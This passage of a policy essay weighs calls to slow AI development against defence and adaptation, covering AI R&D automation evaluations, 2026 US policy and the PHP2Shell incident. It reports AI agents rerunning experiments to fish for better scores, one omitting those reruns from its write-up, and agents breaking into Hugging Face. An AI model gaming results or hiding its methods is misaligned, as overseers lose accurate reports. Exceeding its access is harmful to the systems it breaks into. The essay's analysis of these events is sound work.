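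Belrose's other main argument is that AI capabilities could jump when a pause ends. Chips would keep improving during the pause, since most proposals cover only the training of models. She calculated that if the amount of computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, computation would be 16 times cheaper after ten years and 256 times cheaper after twenty. Once the pause ended, developers could use all the extra computation at once to train much more capable models, skipping the intermediate ones on which researchers could have tested their methods. A government could in theory lift the pause gradually, but she doubted that it would, because progress in other countries would put it under pressure to end the pause quickly.

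This danger grows with the length of the pause. At her rate of improvement, a one-year pause makes calculation only about 1.3 times cheaper, a small jump by the industry's standards. A twenty-year halt would lead to a much larger one. The AI Futures Project accepts that international agreements carry this danger, and calls the unused compute "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. Its separate plan for an international deal includes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could gain by walking out. It thinks such measures matter less for a shorter slowdown in one country.

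That may be too relaxed, because repealing a rule could also cause a jump, even if chips got no cheaper. Suppose a company has been using 5% of its compute to make models more capable, under the second option, and the government repeals the rule. If the company raises that share to 50%, it has ten times as much compute for this research without buying more chips. A domestic slowdown that ends on a fixed date could therefore produce the sort of leap that Belrose feared, even after a year. Regulators could avoid this by raising the permitted share in small steps, if politics allowed it.

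Belrose also assumed that progress without a pause would be gradual. She expected diminishing returns because each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. She thought developers could therefore use each well-tested generation of AI to help align the next. On that assumption, a pause replaces steady progress with a risky jump. But if AI systems are about to take over the work of improving AI, the jump may come even without a pause, and slowing down could be a way to avoid it.

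### How near automated AI research is

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could match a recent human invention that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and told them to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access. Like a human researcher, they had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

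Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its technique made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have borrowed from older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A company that used such results would need people to check each one, and would lose much of the benefit of automating the work.

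GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Owen and Bye were preparing their results. The human paper was probably in their training data, so the test could show whether they could carry out the method but no longer whether they could invent it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning its source, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

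One invention is a small sample, and Epoch tested only public models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, gives more cause for concern. As Lorica summarises it, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

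Epoch and METR were measuring different things. AI can speed up a large team of researchers without being able to replace any of them on a whole project. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later phase of training for Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on its own from fairly vague instructions. That is real research work, but it is far from inventing a better way to train. The AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation" and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the stage at which no human needs to intervene. Frontier companies are well into R&D automation, but Epoch's results suggest that the public models of autumn 2026 had not reached full self-improvement.

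This supports the claim that the most feared capability has not yet been built, so a slowdown could still delay it. It does not show how long that will remain true. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

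A government that waited to slow development until AI could do a software engineer's whole job would need a reliable way to tell when that had happened. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so the tests are getting less reliable just as their results start to matter.

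## The case that calls change norms and rules even without a pause

A call to slow AI can change norms and rules even if no company stops training. A legislature might fund an inspectorate, or an engineer who was afraid to object might find that her chief executive has signed a letter calling for a slowdown. People who defend such calls often have these effects in mind. If they are right, the spread of capable models matters less to whether a call is worth making, because the resulting rules and institutions can apply to whatever developers build next.

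### How a call could work when nobody obeys it

The simplest way calls to slow AI research change norms is by making that position respectable. A researcher who says on her own that her company is moving too fast risks looking like an alarmist. Once a thousand people in her industry have signed a statement to that effect, she can make the same argument in a budget meeting with less risk.

A call also gives scattered people a shared demand. Company staff, civil servants and legislators may all be uneasy about AI but want different things done about it, which makes them easy to ignore. A short text solves this problem, usually by asking for something vague enough that all of them can sign it.

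Some calls lead to tools that a government can use later. The staff letter of July 2026 asked for such tools. Nobody could enforce a limit on the pace of AI research without inspectors inside the companies, even though inspectors don't slow research themselves. Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

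A call can also change developers' plans by changing what rules they expect. A company deciding whether to build a data centre has to guess what the law will be when it opens. If its managers think a limit on training is likely, they may design it to run models for customers instead of training new ones, or hire safety staff early. But a call can also backfire, because managers who expect a limit in eighteen months have a good reason to train their biggest model before then.

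### Finnemore and Sikkink on how norms spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how causes of this kind succeed. It defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" and divides a norm's life into three stages. In the first, norm emergence, people it calls norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard. They name a problem and frame it so that conduct everyone had thought normal starts to look wrong. They usually need an organisation as a platform, such as the Red Cross, which early campaigners for wounded soldiers used.

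If the entrepreneurs persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at roughly a third of all states. Many norms never get that far. Some states count for more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Finnemore and Sikkink call these critical states, and a country that makes landmines is one when the norm is a ban on landmines. After the tipping point comes the norm cascade, in which states adopt the norm quickly, often without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to conform and to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as people in most countries have with women's right to vote.

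The theory is mainly about states, but the actors who would have to slow down include half a dozen companies, and it fits them fairly well. Amodei describes something like a small cascade among AI companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The companies want to be well thought of, partly because talent is scarce. However, Amodei is not a neutral source, and he refers to the practice only as "X".

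### What followed the letter of 2023

No leading developer paused after the open letter of March 2023. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. Investors kept putting large sums into AI for years afterwards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic hoped to go public at more than $2 trillion.

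Governments did more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in this period OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models, the European Union rushed to extend its draft AI Act to generative models, and governments gathered for an AI Safety Summit. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. None of these measures limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

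It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out when it appeared, so officials had plenty of reason to act without it. The clearest link is in the European Parliament, where a group of members working on the AI Act published their own letter in April 2023 that cited the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they asked for a world summit. Britain hosted one that November. This is decent evidence that the letter helped put AI on the political agenda, though it doesn't show that the letter persuaded anyone to stop.

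Much of what governments did in 2023 was gone two years later. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, President Trump told officials in January 2025 to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. International meetings turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm never reached its tipping point, so a change of government in one critical state was enough to set it back.

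Two results lasted longer than most of the declarations. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began as a government taskforce in 2023, still tests frontier models. CSIS also sees an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will test for dangers and what they will do if they find any. This suggests that calls work more by producing institutions and procedures than by changing minds.

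### From the staff letter to the White House accord

American policy had begun to move before the first large call of 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months began to take them seriously. By early May, the White House was considering a working group to oversee pre-release tests of powerful models, according to a Future of Life Institute statement, *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). In June, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei wanted mandatory tests, which went further than an executive order Trump had already issued.

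Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of frontier developers, on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill had gone from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress. The staff letter came five days after the bill was introduced, so it cannot have caused any of this.

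The letter, which Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed, supplied the word "pacing". In August, Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a blog post introducing an analysis by the Institute for Progress, used "pacing" as the name of an existing debate and said its biggest question was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Finnemore and Sikkink would call this framing. A chief executive who asks for a pause seems to be asking his own company to stop, but one who asks for pacing can want slower progress and still say, as Amodei does, that pausing would be a mistake.

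*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The accident prompted one of the few real halts of the year.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that when Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, Musk replied that Amodei was right and Altman also backed slower development. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*,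 called it a rare moment of agreement between rivals. Since Amodei had rejected a pause in 2023, this is the best evidence that slowing down has become a respectable position, at least among people who run AI companies. However, their own models' behavior probably affected them more than any letter.

#### Evaluators, the accord and the hotline

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, as it had promised in September. The link between call and result is certain here because the same company was responsible for both. For the same reason, this case is little evidence of whether a call can influence anyone else.

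The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, is a better test. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should oversee all of this work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these controls limits how fast a company may improve its models.

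The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might make sense one day. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

The administration did follow up on the accord. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the body responsible for the accord had formally adopted its charter. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*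 (2026), still described the accord as nonbinding. The Chinese technology site IT Home pointed out that nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor; until somebody does, auditors can't do much. An auditor hired by the company may also see much less than an evaluator with the permanent, employee-like access that Amodei asked for.

The agreement with China had even less substance. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay, but he probably had little to do with it. The White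 House announced it only thirteen days after his first essay, and Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* notes that economic officials from both countries had discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York before the summit.

### Which measures limit pace

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had three AI bills, including the Sanders ban, but no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

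By December, Congress had stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, a federal AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim thinks that would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

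| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary, under way | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary, deadlines set | None |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | None, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Not passed | None on development; a model would need approval before release |
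| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A regulator could cap how fast capabilities grow |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Not passed | Halts advanced development until rules exist |

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Raschka calculated that the best open-weight models lag the best proprietary models by about three months. If that lag holds, people will have been downloading models as strong as today's best for more than a year by the time the regulator can set its first limit.

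Two norms are therefore spreading at different speeds. Six large American companies have signed on to the idea that outsiders should check frontier models, and every serious bill includes it. The idea that developers should go slower is still emerging. The companies' leaders have endorsed it, but neither the United States nor China has, and no norm about frontier AI can achieve much without both countries. Most of the change that can plausibly be credited to the calls of 2026 is in outside inspection, which could make a slowdown enforceable later but could also become a substitute for one.

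### Did the calls move public opinion?

In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The poll came out less than four weeks after Amodei's essay, and a single poll cannot show whether opinion had changed since the essay.

Older surveys suggest that the public was worried well before the companies' chief executives were asking for a slowdown in 2026, so the executives seem to have followed public opinion more than they led it. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years. The pause letter appeared during that rise, but GPT-4 also came out then and many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, so the surveys cannot isolate the letter's effect.

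Public opinion may also explain the bills better than calls to slow AI research do. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. It also ran articles by a Republican and a Democrat who each urged their own party to respond to voters' worries about AI. The Republican, Nathaniel Moran, wanted safeguards that would still let America move fast. Voters who tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast are not committing to a particular law, and a politician can respond to that worry with audits alone.

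### Other explanations for 2026

The people who demanded action in September mostly cited the incidents as their reason. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems, wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mascellino connects the accord's language on models that hack other systems to disclosures by three of the companies that signed it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a broad coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies opened their letter to Senate leaders with the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

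That last detail complicates things, because a whistleblower who goes public is making a kind of call. Solender likewise dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. In the coalition's letter, many groups settled on a shared demand for binding standards, independent audits and protection for state laws. They didn't ask anyone to slow down, even though the signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter.

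Faster AI progress is the other obvious explanation for the policies. Mythos had changed minds in the White House months before the staff letter, and it was one of Amodei's reasons for the September essay, alongside the OpenAI incident. If the same events produced both the calls and the policies, the policies would have followed the calls even if no official had read one. For example, on 10 September, two days before the essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

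Commercial interest could explain the accord in particular. A voluntary promise is less of a burden on a company than a law, and may help delay one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Signing the accord at the White House would have helped a company in that position even if nobody had called for a slowdown.

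### How calls can backfire

Companies may learn from each call they ignore that doing so has no consequences. Finnemore and Sikkink's cascade works because states care how they look when they stay outside a norm, and nobody looked bad for training a model in the summer of 2023. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that he had been leaning towards seeing the calls of 2026 as "purely performative", but then decided that the question almost didn't matter, because the United States and China both had such strong reasons to keep going. Still, the failure of the 2023 letter did not stop far more powerful people from making a similar request three years later. A call that succeeds only in name may do more damage than one that fails. If officials come to agree with Sacks that the accord has dealt with the problem, the calls that preceded it will have made a binding law less likely.

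Critics also see the calls as regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition. Sacks used the phrase to describe Amodei's November proposals. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which gave the critics some support. Audits and licences also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so the charge has some force against the MONITOR Act's approval system. It has less force against a speed limit on self-improvement, which would mainly restrict companies with a much stronger model waiting to be used and let followers gain ground. Trump made the opposite complaint in a post linked from Solender's article, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump and Sacks, his adviser,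 cannot both be right about the motive, and a proposal that benefits its author may still reduce the danger.

The September essay also annoyed the Chinese government, whose agreement its third step requires. In it, Amodei had warned that everyone, not only Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said such talk would only disrupt global AI governance. Trying to reassure Washington about China in this way is almost bound to offend Beijing. The damage seems to have been limited, because China agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks later. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that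 AI could threaten humanity. Beijing may object less to the idea of restraint than to hearing it from an American company that also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

### What would separate cause from coincidence

The wording of the bills is the most promising place to look for evidence that the calls influenced legislation. A summer of hacking incidents would lead lawmakers to write rules about testing and containment even without the calls. It would not so obviously lead them to cap the growth of capabilities, which the people calling for pacing wanted. The SAFE AI Act contains such a cap, along with evaluators inside the companies, and Hashim calls it the first bill to tackle pacing directly. The cap is the best sign so far that the calls had an effect. If earlier drafts show that it was added after 28 July or 12 September, the calls probably contributed to it, but if the sponsors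 already had it in the spring, the calls did not.

Comparing countries would help separate the effect of the calls from the effect of the incidents. Governments everywhere could read about the OpenAI agents, but the July letter asked only the US government to act. If governments that nobody had petitioned tightened their rules just as quickly, the incident was probably enough by itself. To measure the staff letter's effect on public opinion, a pollster could show it to a random half of a sample and ask everyone the same questions a few weeks later.

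Any effect on developers' plans should show in their training schedules and spending, especially at companies that did not make the calls. A delay at Meta or xAI before any law required it would be stronger evidence than another delay at Anthropic. Lobbying records matter too. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, on the "long history" of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If the companies whose leaders endorsed pacing in September lobby to remove the cap from the SAFE AI Act, their endorsements changed very little about what they want.

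## The case for defending against what has spread instead

Faster software fixes, tighter control of laboratory supplies and stockpiled masks help defend against both the models that criminals have already downloaded and future ones, whoever builds them. Some researchers therefore want society to accept that AI capabilities will spread and focus on defence. Others want both defence and limits on AI, because each addresses dangers that the other misses.

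### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain a powerful AI capability, for instance through export controls on chips, licences to build models or a ban on open weights. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of the 2023 letter, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on it. They write that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that even the high cost of training the best ones is insignificant to a state or a rich company. As that cost falls, governments have to watch ever smaller developers, so enforcement becomes harsher and less practical.

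They also think nonproliferation is brittle. If a country's safety depends on keeping a capability scarce, a single theft or leak can undo the policy, and the country will have neglected its other defences. Scarcity also means that many applications rely on the same few models, so a flaw in one model exposes every application that uses it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

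Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Most of the measures they list would help however AI turns out, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and incentives for software developers to use AI to defend their products. They list open model releases separately, as a measure that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They grant that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence. Someone who expects it can therefore accept most of their programme and still want restrictions on frontier AI.

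### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Defence includes much more than protective software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to an AI harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Slowdowns and restrictions act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes those two as given and acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage.

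One of the paper's examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to its files. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. To limit the damage from a successful theft, it can keep false documents on its servers so that a foreign buyer cannot tell which designs are real. For terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, the remedies include backup systems and rapid repair plans. None of these measures requires the defender to know which model the attacker used or how they got it.

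Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and compare using both to cutting carbon emissions while preparing for a warmer climate.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Most of these defences take time to put in place. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should concentrate on using the time they have. Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models are at the moment, which only developers with enormous computing clusters can build. A fixed-capability target is a set level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive, but matching it then rapidly becomes cheaper. Toner writes that a task that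 needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Keeping a fixed AI capability from terrorists would require surveillance to widen in the same way. But for a while after a capability first appears, only a few developers have it, and everyone else can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer, and she would count it as starting even earlier if people can clearly forecast the capability.

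Most calls to slow AI target frontier AI, and Toner says her argument doesn't apply to those. It counts against trying to keep hacking tools from criminals permanently, but not against limiting how fast the few companies that can train the strongest models move ahead.

### How long defenders are exposed

Suppose a capability becomes widely available L months after it first appears, and the defence against it takes M months from the same date. The exposed period, when attackers have the capability but defenders aren't ready, lasts M minus L months, or zero if L is larger. If defenders start work before the capability appears, their head start shortens the exposed period by the same amount, down to a minimum of zero. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

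| Case | Defence takes (M) | Spreads after (L) | Head start | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 3 months | 6 months | None | None |
| Vaccine programme | 24 months | 6 months | None | 18 months |
| Vaccine programme, spread delayed by 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| Vaccine programme, frontier slowed by 12 months, work starts when the capability appears | 24 months | 6 months | None | 18 months |
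| Vaccine programme, frontier slowed by 12 months, work starts at once | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few trusted users first and widens access gradually, lengthens the buffer by raising L. Protecting the weights from theft keeps L from falling suddenly. Chip controls may raise L by slowing followers. But L depends on whether release, theft or a follower's model spreads the capability first. If a company withholds a model for a year and a follower matches it after six months, the buffer is six months, and withholding the model for the rest of the year doesn't help defenders.

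Slowing the frontier, by contrast, delays the whole buffer without changing its length if followers slow down too, and shortens it if they don't. Even if they do, a government that waits to see the capability before funding a vaccine is exposed for just as long as it would have been without the slowdown. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to prepare, which requires a good idea of what is coming. This makes forecasting unusually valuable, and Toner wants more of it, including trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons.

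The sum leaves out how bad the exposed period would be. Eighteen months without a vaccine could do far more harm than eighteen months of extra burglary. The sum also assumes that a capability first appears in a new model. Toner worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. L would then be close to zero, and even a three-month fix would leave people exposed for about three months.

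### The open-weights letter and Amodei's answer

In July 2026 much of the technology industry took up the argument that wide access helps defenders. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July a group of companies responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, the last two of which had at first abstained.

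The signatories admit that open weights carry risks, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many independent teams working with open models can find and fix more flaws, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

Defenders need good models, but not necessarily open ones. A hospital could rent a closed model to check its systems. The better argument for open weights is that the hospital could run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and could not lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers did when export controls took two models out of service. An attacker values the same advantages, so whether open weights help defenders more than attackers depends on which side puts the model to use faster.

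In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue from history that defenders usually come out ahead in cybersecurity. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have been better than people at finding flaws for years. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they think AI might upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

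Amodei replied to the letter on Anthropic's website three days after it appeared. He agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but denied that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to settle the question case by case, and he accepted that this would work only if China took part. Both sides had money at stake. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, while Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models.

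*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the United States spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models with the dangerous skills removed and with safeguards that users can't easily strip out. An attacker can choose the least safe model that is good enough for the job, so the plan would reduce the danger only if developers elsewhere, above all in China, adopted the same methods. Hedlin hopes they would, and points out that the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

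### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The best recent test of whether defence can keep up began with two old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers noticed several worrying bugs in it, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers did not fix them. Earlier this year a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, turned them into working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password.

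Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, and months of secret preparation followed. The largest web hosts got the fix before the foundation published it on 21 October. The flaws stayed mostly secret, but Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reported mass activity shortly after the fix came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions.

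By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at Perplexity had captured 35 successful break-ins, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Nobody had reported the mass break-ins that the industry had feared. In early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that no catastrophe had occurred by then.

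The buffer here came from secrecy about two particular flaws, not from a lag between AI models. A large host that installed the fix early was exposed briefly or not at all. The owner of a small website could not start installing it until 21 October, when attacks were already under way. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. The table's three-month figure for a software fix is therefore too simple, because M ends at a different time for each defender and may never end for a server that nobody maintains.

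Luck helped as well. Whittaker thinks most attackers failed because the flaws were hard to exploit. When a flaw is easier to exploit, defenders may have little time. WordPress, the popular website software, had issued an emergency fix for such a flaw on 17 July, and UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the warning. PHP may not stay hard to attack, either. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said his company had an unpublished attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers.

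Defence also has to keep working. In *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) described on 23 November another PHP flaw that reopened the same route into servers. The PHP Foundation was meanwhile receiving more bug reports but had about the same number of contributors. If AI keeps finding flaws faster and nobody pays for more maintainers, M will grow even though each fix is quick to write. The October case is good evidence that coordinated defenders can keep up with AI-assisted hacking for now, but weaker evidence about the small organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, because nobody warned those in advance.

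### Biology, where the defence may take years

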